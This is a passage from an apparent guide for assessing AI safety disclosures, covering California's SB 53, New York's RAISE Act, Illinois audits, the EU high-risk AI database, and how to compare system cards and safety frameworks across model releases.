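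### Who checks the reports

A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) reviewed it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *Trust but Verify*. They explain that the law trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. They call the law a "critical first step" that produces evidence for later policy.

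Their main findings on the disclosures are that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning the people and organizations able to test companies' claims, and to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. The state also still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. That decision directly affects transparency reports, because a vague framework requires only vague assessments.

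Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list what California lacks, and in doing so largely concede an earlier objection by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the law lacks checks. The section on transparency reports doesn't require any official to review a report before or after publication. For now, an assessor should treat the results in a system card as claims the company made under a legal ban on misleading statements, not as claims that California has checked.

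One of the review's authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential summaries. An adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. The review discloses these moves, and all three people did their work on it before moving. The moves are still worth mentioning when citing the review as independent support for the law.

### The public part of Europe's model reports

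Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also write a report on each model with systemic risk. It covers many of the same topics as a Californian transparency report, in more depth, but goes to the AI Office. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of SB 53, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, identifies this as a notable difference between the two systems.

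That is true of the full report, but under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories also undertake to publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards. They have to do this only if, and to the extent that, it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company can reasonably argue that its system card already serves this purpose, so an assessor should look for a separate European summary but not count its absence as a breach. If one exists, its most useful parts are likely to be those on risks outside California's definition of catastrophic risk, such as harmful manipulation.

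## What New York and Illinois will add from 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's new law on advanced AI, SB 315, phases in between that date and 1 January 2028, and in September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. No developer has yet had to publish anything under these laws, so they can be judged only by their wording. They will probably give assessors few new facts in 2027. The first new kind of evidence is likely to be Illinois's audit reports, in 2028 at the earliest.

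### New York's framework and transparency report

The March 2026 amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also points to notable differences. The two laws require the same contents in the framework and the transparency report, but their instructions for the framework differ slightly. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while the RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten.

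OpenAI's statement that it "may" seek input from outside experts probably satisfies California's law, but it seems less likely to meet New York's stricter requirement for a detailed account of how OpenAI handles outside assessment. The difference could matter because New York's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", though no court has interpreted that phrase. An assessor can look for changes by saving every framework in December 2026 and comparing it with the version online in January 2027. If a company has only added the name of New York's law, the stricter wording has had no visible effect on its framework.

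New York's transparency report has the same fields as California's, and a system card can again serve as the report. Developers must publish one when they deploy a new or substantially modified model, so GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, needs no New York report in its present form. The first reports will come with the first releases of 2027. Reports from smaller developers may be less reliable, because the attorney general can seek these penalties only from large developers.

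### The disclosure statement and the list of developers

New York's main addition is a requirement to register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the new office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November, and developers must register by 1 January.

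Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the rules for the statement, which must give the developer's names and addresses, three contacts, and its main owners. A private company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must name only owners of at least 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

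The office has to publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the law doesn't require it to publish the statements. The law excludes only contact details from publication, which suggests that the office could add other information to the list, such as each developer's owners. Someone who wants a full statement could try requesting it under New York's freedom of information law. The RAISE Act exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments from that law but doesn't mention disclosure statements, although the freedom of information law's general exceptions may still apply.

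The required contents do not identify a developer's models, so the list will help an assessor count companies but not calculate what share of models have a transparency report. The list may also have gaps, because the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The statute sets no date for publishing the list, so an assessor should record when it first appears and save each version.

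### What repeats California and what is new

| Item | California | New York | What an assessor gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | More detail, if companies take the wording seriously |
| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | The same | Nothing |
| Transparency report | Basic facts from all frontier developers, risk results from large ones | The same | Nothing |
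| Redactions | Allowed for specified reasons, with a justification | The same | Nothing |
| Disclosure statement | None | Filed with DIGIT | Little, unless the office releases it |
| List of large developers | None | Published by DIGIT | A partial count of companies |
| Rules on further disclosure | No comparable general power | DIGIT may adopt them | Possibly a common format |
| State's annual report | Published from 2027 | Sent to the governor and legislative leaders from 2028 | Uncertain |

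The annual report could be the most interesting item if it becomes public. It must include anonymized information about incidents and whatever else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could cover the office's own view of the frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes it as a report for the governor and the legislature's leadership, and the statute does not expressly require its publication. The act also exempts "any report" that the office sends to another government body from freedom-of-information requests. In context, this seems to mean reports about incidents and internal risks, but a literal reading would include the annual report. California, by contrast, will publish its yearly incident summaries, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure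 Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*.

### What New York's rules could standardize

New York's legislators wrote in the act that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are necessary, but they didn't include a template. DIGIT could create one, since it may adopt rules to implement the act and consider further requirements for reporting or publication. The act's examples of further requirements are information after a critical safety incident, plans and protocols for sharing, and the submission of frameworks to DIGIT.

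A common form for the transparency report would be the most valuable rule for an assessor. It could require every large developer to state the model version tested, which safeguards were switched on, the number of test cases, and who judged the answers, so that companies' reports would at least cover the same items. The power to add publication requirements seems broad enough for this, though nobody has tested it. It is harder to read the act as allowing rules on the tests themselves or the thresholds for danger, so companies' ratings would probably remain incomparable. The reports could also vary in detail, since developers already give very different amounts of detail under the same headings of the European template for training data.

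DIGIT could also use the disclosure statement, since it decides the statement's form and can require additional information. If it asked each developer to list its frontier models and published the answers, assessors would have their first official count of models to measure coverage against.

None of this is likely to happen quickly. Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's new AI oversight office only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Detailed rules could still have effects far beyond New York, because a company that keeps one document for every state would probably rewrite it to satisfy the strictest state's rules.

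### Why two filings of one text are one piece of evidence

From January 2027, a single system card can satisfy both California and New York law. Illinois will also require frameworks and transparency reports, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three states' definitions and requirements are nearly identical. An assessor who searches by law could therefore find the same result three times and conclude that three sources support it.

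The error can be large. In the earlier invented example, the assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and the company's tests clear 95% of harmless models. The table shows the remaining chance that the model is dangerous after the company reports a pass, depending on how many times the assessor counts that pass.

| How often the assessor counts the pass | If the tests wrongly clear 5% of dangerous models | If they wrongly clear 40% |
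|---|---|---|
| Once (correct) | 5% | 30% |
| Twice | 0.3% | 15% |
| Three times | 0.01% | 7% |

Once the company has written the text for California, it will file the same text in New York whether or not the model is dangerous, so the second filing can't change the odds. Counting the pass twice would multiply the error rates as if the company had run two independent tests. With the weaker tests, that gives 0.40² / (0.40² + 0.95²), or 15%. If each copy were counted separately, three copies of a weak result would look almost as reassuring as one result from a much better test.

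A second legal duty might make the company slightly more careful, since an official in another state could now sue over a false statement. That is a reason to trust the statement a little more, but it still counts as one statement rather than two.

It is safest to count each test once, however many documents report it. The log should have one entry for each text, with a column for the laws it was published under. A new cover page is enough to change a file's hash, so the assessor should also compare the plain-text versions to find duplicates. Any difference between versions should get its own entry. For example, a threshold that a company discloses in New York but not in California would be new information.

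The same caution applies to outside testers. If OpenAI summarizes a SecureBio test in its system card and SecureBio describes it in its own report, the assessor has two accounts of one test. SecureBio's account is still useful because OpenAI didn't write it and it may contain details the card leaves out.

### Illinois's annual audits

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that SB 315, signed on 6 July, goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit duty and the duty to have a framework both start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

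Part of each audit should be public. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions requirements to publish the results but gives no details. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must appear within 30 days. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the audit. An assessor should check these details against the act itself before basing plans on them.

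The audit covers only whether the developer complied with its own framework. With access to OpenAI's records, for example, an auditor could confirm that the company assessed its framework each year and wrote a justification before each release, but not that the remaining risk was acceptable, because OpenAI itself decides how much risk is acceptable. The audit would not cover Anthropic's promise to publish Risk Reports as long as that promise remains only in the company's voluntary policy.

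A clean audit of a vague framework would therefore be weak evidence of safety. A finding that a company had missed a specific commitment would be much more informative, if it was not redacted. An assessor should also look for which version of the framework the auditor used, what period the audit covered, and how much the auditor saw, because even independent investigators may be unable to check much. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop (*New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026) that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face breach had limited access to company information and only a few days.

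### California's laws on auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September 2026. CIO Dive describes the two laws as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. The Legislature's summaries mention no requirement that frontier developers undergo an evaluation or audit, so the laws regulate evaluators and auditors more than AI companies.

Under SB 813, a state agency must take steps by 1 January 2028 to select and oversee "independent verification organizations", which have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. It must also convene working groups on standards. According to the summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), each organization will report annually to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. Under an early version of the bill, if a certified model caused harm, courts would have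 presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The final summary includes no such incentive, so it is unclear how many developers will volunteer for certification.

AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bans unregistered people from selling the audits it covers. Pre-enactment text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* defines these as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, they would check procedures, as the Illinois audits do, and would not necessarily test a model. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that legislators loosened a conflict-of-interest rule. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final summary mentions such a ban only during the audit.

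| Law | What it sets up | When | What the public can expect to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audits of large frontier developers | From 1 January 2028 | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | State-designated organizations that assess AI risks | State action due by 1 January 2028 | No promised publication; annual reports go to the agency and Legislature |
| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors | By 1 January 2029 | The register; each audit report goes to the audited company |

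California's register will help an assessor find out who an auditor is, but only Illinois appears to require publication of what an auditor found.

### Proposals in New York

The RAISE Act doesn't require audits, but a bill that two New York legislators introduced at the end of October 2026 would. StateScoop reports that the "RAISE Act 2.0" would have state-licensed examiners evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Developers would also have to tell the state every quarter how much of their AI research is automated. The bill would cover companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, including well-funded young laboratories that a revenue threshold misses.

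New York also plans to open a state center that will conduct "independent" testing of frontier AI systems, according to the governor's office (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*). If the center publishes its results, they could be more useful to an assessor than another copy of a company's system card, because they would come from tests the company didn't run.

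## The EU public database of high-risk AI systems

The EU database will describe AI systems, the products that people use, whereas the documents covered so far describe AI models or the companies that develop them. The AI Act Service Desk explains in the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* that a model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. One model could therefore be used in a recruitment tool, an exam marker and a benefits checker, and each would need its own entry. The database will partly show assessors where organizations use AI on people, and for what, but probably not before late 2027.

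### Who has to register

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or if it serves one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. That annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database, only Annex III systems have to register, so a high-risk AI system in a medical scanner may never appear in it. Most AI isn't high-risk. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations under it.

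The table combines the registration rules in the European Commission's *Article 49* with the list of fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*.

| Who registers | What the public will see |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details, trade name, purpose, a short description of the data and logic, market status, any certificate, member states, declaration of conformity, instructions for use |
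| Provider that judges its Annex III system not to be high-risk | Contact details, trade name, purpose, the legal condition it relies on, market status |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details, a link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where applicable, data protection |
| Any of these, for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control | Nothing |
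| Provider of a system for critical infrastructure | Nothing in the EU database, because registration is national |

Private companies that use a high-risk system do not have to register. They may do so voluntarily, according to the recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but few have a reason to. A bank that scores loan applicants with someone else's software will therefore usually not appear in the database, even though the software has an entry.

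The database has no field for the general-purpose model a system is built on. A provider might name the model in the description of the system's logic or in the instructions, but an assessor can't rely on a search to find every product that runs on, say, GPT-6.2 Astra. This makes it hard to match entries in the database to the training-data summaries and system cards.

### What the restricted section withholds

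Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Article 49 doesn't require anyone to publish even the number of entries in it. An assessor therefore can't tell from the public section whether, for example, a face-recognition system for border guards exists.

The authorities don't see everything either, because providers of these systems submit only seven of the 13 items on the normal list. They leave out the description of data and logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. Public bodies leave out both impact assessments. Statewatch's *Annex II*, an annotated copy of the list from before the 2026 amendments, marks the fields that don't apply to these systems.

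Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, entries on real-world tests of unfinished systems are also visible only to the Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to make them public. Everything else in the database should be public, easy to navigate and machine-readable, so an assessor should be able to download and search it.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

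Providers must register a system in an Annex III area even if they conclude that it isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union kept it, and in the recitals of their final amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

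The shortened form no longer requires providers to summarize their grounds for the exemption or name the member states where they offer the system. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this as a relaxation and notes that providers must still document their assessment. National authorities, but not the public, can request that document.

The loss of the grounds matters more than the loss of the countries, because readers will see a company's claim that its tool performs a narrow procedural task but not the company's reasons for it. In the restricted section, even the claim is missing.

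These entries could still be some of the most useful in the database. If two companies sell similar tools for sorting job applications, and one registers its tool as high-risk while the other claims an exemption, at least one may have misjudged its product. The entries don't show which, but an assessor can use them to ask each company why it classified its tool as it did.

### When registration starts

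Henning's observation that companies might already have to register rests on a literal reading of the amended law. The amendments postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49 is in Section 5, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it.

The duty to register probably has no practical effect yet. Article 6, in Section 1, determines which systems are high-risk and when a provider may claim an exemption. Almost all of that article is postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and until it applies there are no such systems for Article 49 to cover. The provider's duty to register also appears in Article 16, the article on which fines depend, which is in the postponed Section 3. The Service Desk likewise gives December 2027 as the start of the obligations for Annex III systems. Before then, an assessor shouldn't describe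 a missing entry as a breach.

The date could move again. Legislators delayed it partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one of those standards as published.

A less visible rule will leave a bigger hole. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The test is when the first unit of a type and model went on sale, so a company that launched a recruitment tool in 2025 could sell it to new customers in 2029 without registering it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, which may bring many old products in sooner, but providers will have an incentive to call their changes minor.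 (The Service Desk's answer on older systems still gives different dates. The amended article is the one to cite.)

In its first years, the database will therefore mostly hold new products. Systems already widely used in European workplaces and schools by 2027 are the most likely to be missing.

### The database that is already online

The EU database of high-risk AI systems isn't due to open until mid-to-late 2027, but a proof-of-concept site is already public. Its home page, the European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, calls the site "the official database" and says it offers a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU. The only sign that it is a proof of concept is the abbreviation "POC" at the top.

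The database's contents are plainly test data. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems. The entry for one contains "TESTING DATA", and the entry for another contains "ABC". The page includes a system for managing a power grid, although critical infrastructure systems shouldn't be listed there, and it puts an agricultural monitoring system under essential services. One of the 18 companies on the European Commission's *Providers* page gives Google's home page as its website.

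Other entries are easier to mistake for real ones. On the European Commission's *Deployments* page, the German federal police appear to use a recalled chatbot, and the city of Vienna a system called VisionAI 3000. Of the 15 deployments shown, 11 have the same date, 18 June 2026, and six are of VisionAI 3000. Someone who scraped the page could report 22 public deployments of high-risk AI in Europe, but the page isn't evidence that any exist. It is useful only as a preview of the layout, which gives each system an identification number, an area of use and a market status, and lets visitors filter the list.

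### What an entry would tell an assessor

Suppose an Irish company registers RankWell, an invented recruitment tool, in 2028.

| Field | RankWell's entry | What an assessor could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ranks applicants for office jobs | What the company says the tool is for |
| Data and logic | A language model compares CVs with the job description | The kind of technology, though perhaps not the model |
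| Status | On the market | Employers can buy it |
| Member states | Belgium, Poland, Spain | Where the company offers it |
| Certificate | None | Nothing, since only biometric systems in Annex III can need an outside body's certificate |
| Declaration of conformity | Attached | The company declares that it meets the Act's requirements |
| Instructions for use | Attached | The accuracy that the company says to expect |

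The entry is enough to establish that a tool of this kind is on sale in three countries. Before the database existed, an assessor might have had to infer that from advertising and trade fairs. The entry wouldn't show how many employers bought RankWell, how many applicants it ranked, or whether recruiters ever overruled it.

Annex VIII has no field for the error rate, but Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the provider tested the system against and that users can expect. The instructions attached to the entry may therefore be its most valuable part. But the figure comes from the company's own tests, which may have used tidier applications than employers receive. If RankWell works well on the test data, the entry will look the same whether it works well or badly on Polish CVs.

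The database contains almost no information about harm. Providers report serious incidents to authorities, and the database has no field for them. The closest thing to a warning is the status "recalled", which would show that something went wrong, but not what, or how many people it affected. The status "on the market" is not evidence that nobody has complained about a system.

If a public employment agency used RankWell, its own entry would add summaries of its fundamental rights assessment and, where applicable, its data protection assessment. These summaries are the only part of the database where a user of the system, rather than its seller, has to describe risks. They may contain little detail, because the 2026 amendments let public bodies refer to the data protection assessment in the fundamental rights assessment instead of repeating it. The amendments also require the AI Office to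 produce a questionnaire template, which could at least make the assessments easier to compare.

### Why a count of entries doesn't measure deployment

Each entry in the database stands for a product, so the number of entries will not measure how widely high-risk AI is used in Europe. Suppose RankWell has 4,000 private customers that screen five million applicants a year, while 12 city governments use a rival tool to screen 2,000. The database would show one system for each company, plus 12 deployments of the rival and none of RankWell. RankWell would appear to be less widely used, even though it screens 2,500 times as many people.

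Trends in the number of entries have the same problem. The number may jump after December 2027 and again around August 2030, the deadline for older public-sector systems, even if AI use does not grow. A country may also have many entries only because its authorities are stricter. Counts by area of use will be distorted too, because the public total for law enforcement and migration will be zero by design.

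### How the Dutch and British registers filled

The EU database has no track record to judge, but two older registers of government algorithms do. The AI Act's fines did not apply to either, so they probably show what happens when the pressure to register is weak.

The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022, and public bodies could choose whether to use it. For *Focus on AI in central government*, published in October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organizations what AI systems they had. They reported 433, of which only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. The 433 included experiments, so coverage of the systems in regular use may have been better. Readers could not have inferred the low coverage from the register's size alone, because it held several hundred entries at the time, many of which came from local governments or described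 simple algorithms that weren't AI.

The auditors also found that, for 35% of the systems in use, the organizations didn't know whether the system performed as expected. A register can't publish information that these organizations never collected, so adding better fields to the EU database wouldn't remove this limit.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a common form that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The government introduced it in November 2021 and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. *UK government failing to list use of AI on mandatory register* (The Guardian, November 2024) found only nine records, none of them for tools used by the Home Office, the police or the welfare system. In a National Audit Office survey published in March 2024, 32 of 87 government bodies said they had deployed AI. The standard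 may not have covered some of their tools, but it is unlikely to have excluded most of them.

By January 2025 the register had 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (March 2025), which still criticized the slow progress. The number had more than tripled in about two months because British departments caught up on paperwork after public criticism, not because they had tripled their use of AI. Both registers have had time to grow since, so these figures are evidence of how registers start, not of their size today.

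The EU database has some advantages over both. Providers that fail to register a high-risk system will risk fines, and the Act bars public bodies from using one that is missing from the database, which gives vendors a commercial reason to register. Coverage of new systems sold to governments may therefore be fairly good. The Dutch result is a reason for caution about systems sold to private customers, who face no such rule. To measure coverage, an assessor will need a count from outside the database, as the Dutch auditors had, perhaps from a survey or public procurement notices.

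The British form is better on content. It has fields for how often and at what scale public bodies use a tool, and for how well the model performs, although the quality of the answers varies. If a British department also uses a product listed in the EU database, the British record may supply some of the information missing from the EU entry.

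## Comparing documents over time

The EU database has no history yet, but companies have been publishing transparency reports under SB 53 for eleven months. OpenAI issued system cards, or additions to them, in at least eight of those months. An assessor can compare one company's reports to see whether its models are becoming more dangerous and whether it tests them as thoroughly as before, and compare successive versions of its framework to see whether its promises are getting stronger or weaker. Both comparisons are easy to get wrong, because companies change their tests, risk levels and wording as well as their models.

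### What breaks a series of reports

Even the same model's score on the same test can change from one system card to the next. OpenAI reruns tests on older models for each new card and warns that the scores may "vary slightly" from those it published at launch, but some vary a lot. The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) with its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026).

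| Model and test | March card | April card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, safe answers about nonviolent wrongdoing | 83.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.2, the same test | 92.3% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.1, resisting prompt injection through connected services | 78.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4, HealthBench | 62.6% | 54.0% |

An assessor who took GPT-5.2's score on wrongdoing from the March card and GPT-5.5's from the April card would report a rise from 92.3% to 99.3%, but both models score 99.3% in the April card. On HealthBench, the same mistake would show a fall from 62.6% for GPT-5.4 to 56.5% for GPT-5.5, although OpenAI measured a gain of 2.5 points. OpenAI explains that the HealthBench change comes from a new version of the test and a penalty for long answers. For the other tests, it gives only the general warning.

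Another problem is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI built harder tests of forbidden content for this reason. Sometimes no harder test is ready, and the series of scores ends. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about that model primarily on a survey of 16 employees. A survey may be a sensible substitute, but its results can't be compared directly with the earlier scores.

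Risk levels can change too. Zhu quotes two versions of a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework. In version 2.0, "Machine Learning R&D uplift level 1" included a substantial speedup in AI progress, "e.g. 2x", over 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0 calls it "ML R&D acceleration level 1" and compares progress only with "historical rates". A level can also keep its name while its consequence changes. Meta used to bar releasing models at its "high" level, but since April 2026 it has allowed deploying them with sufficient mitigations.

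A company's series of reports may skip some model updates. SB 53 requires a new report when a company deploys a "substantially modified" model, but leaves each company to describe how it decides which models qualify. Gallagher describes a case involving this kind of discretion. In February 2026, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to new evaluations after a "material increase in performance", but a spokesperson said that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated mode had already been running on that model.

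Reports often omit smaller changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that sell access to their models. Six publish safety comparisons between versions, but none lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one the company evaluated. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers. A large shift in capability or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behavior would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or a safety filter would require a log entry. They haven't settled the thresholds, and they acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the tests that define those thresholds.

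One document may also cover several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers Sol, Terra and Luna. In August, OpenAI updated Sol and Luna under the same names, but some of its products kept the older versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the update, therefore distinguishes "July" and "August" models. Anthropic released a single model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with stricter safeguards on Fable, so a safeguard test can give different results for the same model.

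Companies sometimes infer one model's results from another's. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This comparison sets an upper limit on Opus 5's general capability, so an assessor should record it as a limit instead of copying Fable 5's scores into the row for Opus 5.

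### Coding each release against fixed questions

It is tempting to read the newest report first and then look for the same things in older ones. Tests that the company has dropped would then never come up. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Write the questions before opening the reports. For example, which tests of biological risk did the company run, what level did it assign, and who outside the company took part?
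2. Choose one line of models, such as each flagship. A cheap, fast model released between two flagships would look like a sudden drop in capability.
3. Give every model version its own row, even if several share a document. Note the framework version in force on the release date.
4. Answer every question for every row, with the exact words and the page. "Not mentioned" is an answer.
5. Mark each test as continuing, new, changed, stopped with a reason, or stopped without one.
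6. Don't draw a line across a break unless at least one model took both versions of the test.

The same layout works for other documents. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* has one row for each field of each model's training-data summary and records the size bands as ranks from 1 to 3, which can be compared but not added up.

The table shows the results of the coding for three of OpenAI's cards from the spring of 2026. It uses the tests of biological and cyber capabilities that OpenAI names in each card's contents list.

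| Tests | GPT-5.4 Thinking, 5 March | GPT-5.5, 23 April | GPT-5.5 Instant, 5 May | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests: virology troubleshooting, ProtocolQA, tacit knowledge, TroubleshootingBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continuing |
| Three biology tests: biochemistry knowledge, protein binding, DNA sequence design | No | Yes | No | New, then stopped |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio and CAISI | No | Yes | No | New, then stopped |
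| Three cyber tests: capture-the-flag challenges, CVE-Bench, cyber range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Continuing |

OpenAI used all seven continuing tests for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they form a series covering four releases. The new biology tests appear for only one. OpenAI may have left them out for GPT-5.5 Instant because it considered that model less capable. The second step matters because such an omission would apply only to that product line, not to all of the company's testing. Matching test names is also only a first check, because OpenAI could change a test's questions or grading without renaming it.

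Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI kept all three of its tests of AI self-improvement and added a fourth. It removed two tests of how models respond to harmful images, explaining that other tests cover the same harms. It also stopped reporting how well models resist prompt injection through function calls, which are requests a model sends to other software. GPT-5.4 had scored 97.8% on this, down from 99.6% for GPT-5.2. The prompt injection section of GPT-5.5's April card covers only connected services and gives no reason for the change. The unexplained omission after a lower score is a good reason to ask OpenAI about it, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.5 scored lower still.

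When a test changes, a model scored on both versions can sometimes link the old results with the new ones. In September, OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment tests and added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions to the model's card, so Astra can provide this link. Even when two models keep the same ranking after a test changes, the gap between them may differ. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 scored 0.7 points below GPT-5.2 in the March card (62.6% against 63.3%) and 2.8 points below it in the April card (54.0% against 56.8%). An assessor therefore shouldn't add point differences from before a test change to those from after it.

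The company's own ratings make a shorter but more useful series. OpenAI treated GPT-5.4 as High for cybersecurity in March and GPT-5.6 Sol as High in July, then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in September and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in November. For self-improvement, GPT-5.6 Sol was below High in July and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High in November. The move from High to Critical probably reflects OpenAI's view of the model rather than a change in the definitions, because the latest Preparedness Framework in Zhu's collection, which runs to the summer of 2026, is version 2, from April 2025. An assessor would need to check that version 2 still applied in November.

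### How Zhu measured changes to frameworks

Frameworks are harder to compare than test results because the changes are in the wording. Zhu's study, published in September 2026, is the first systematic attempt to measure how much of a revision companies disclose in their own accounts of it, such as changelogs or blog posts.

Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. A commitment was any statement that bound the company to a practice, from "must" down to "may". Statements in the present tense counted as firm commitments, whereas the procedure given earlier records them as descriptions, so an assessor's own counts may be lower. A change was material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Zhu then sorted each material change by what the company had told its readers:

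- **Announced.** Meta's changelog states that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft used to promise a discussion of improvements to its framework every six months and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction.
- **Silent.** OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to deepen the testing of its models. The next version left third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions this.

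The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account doesn't identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient version doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

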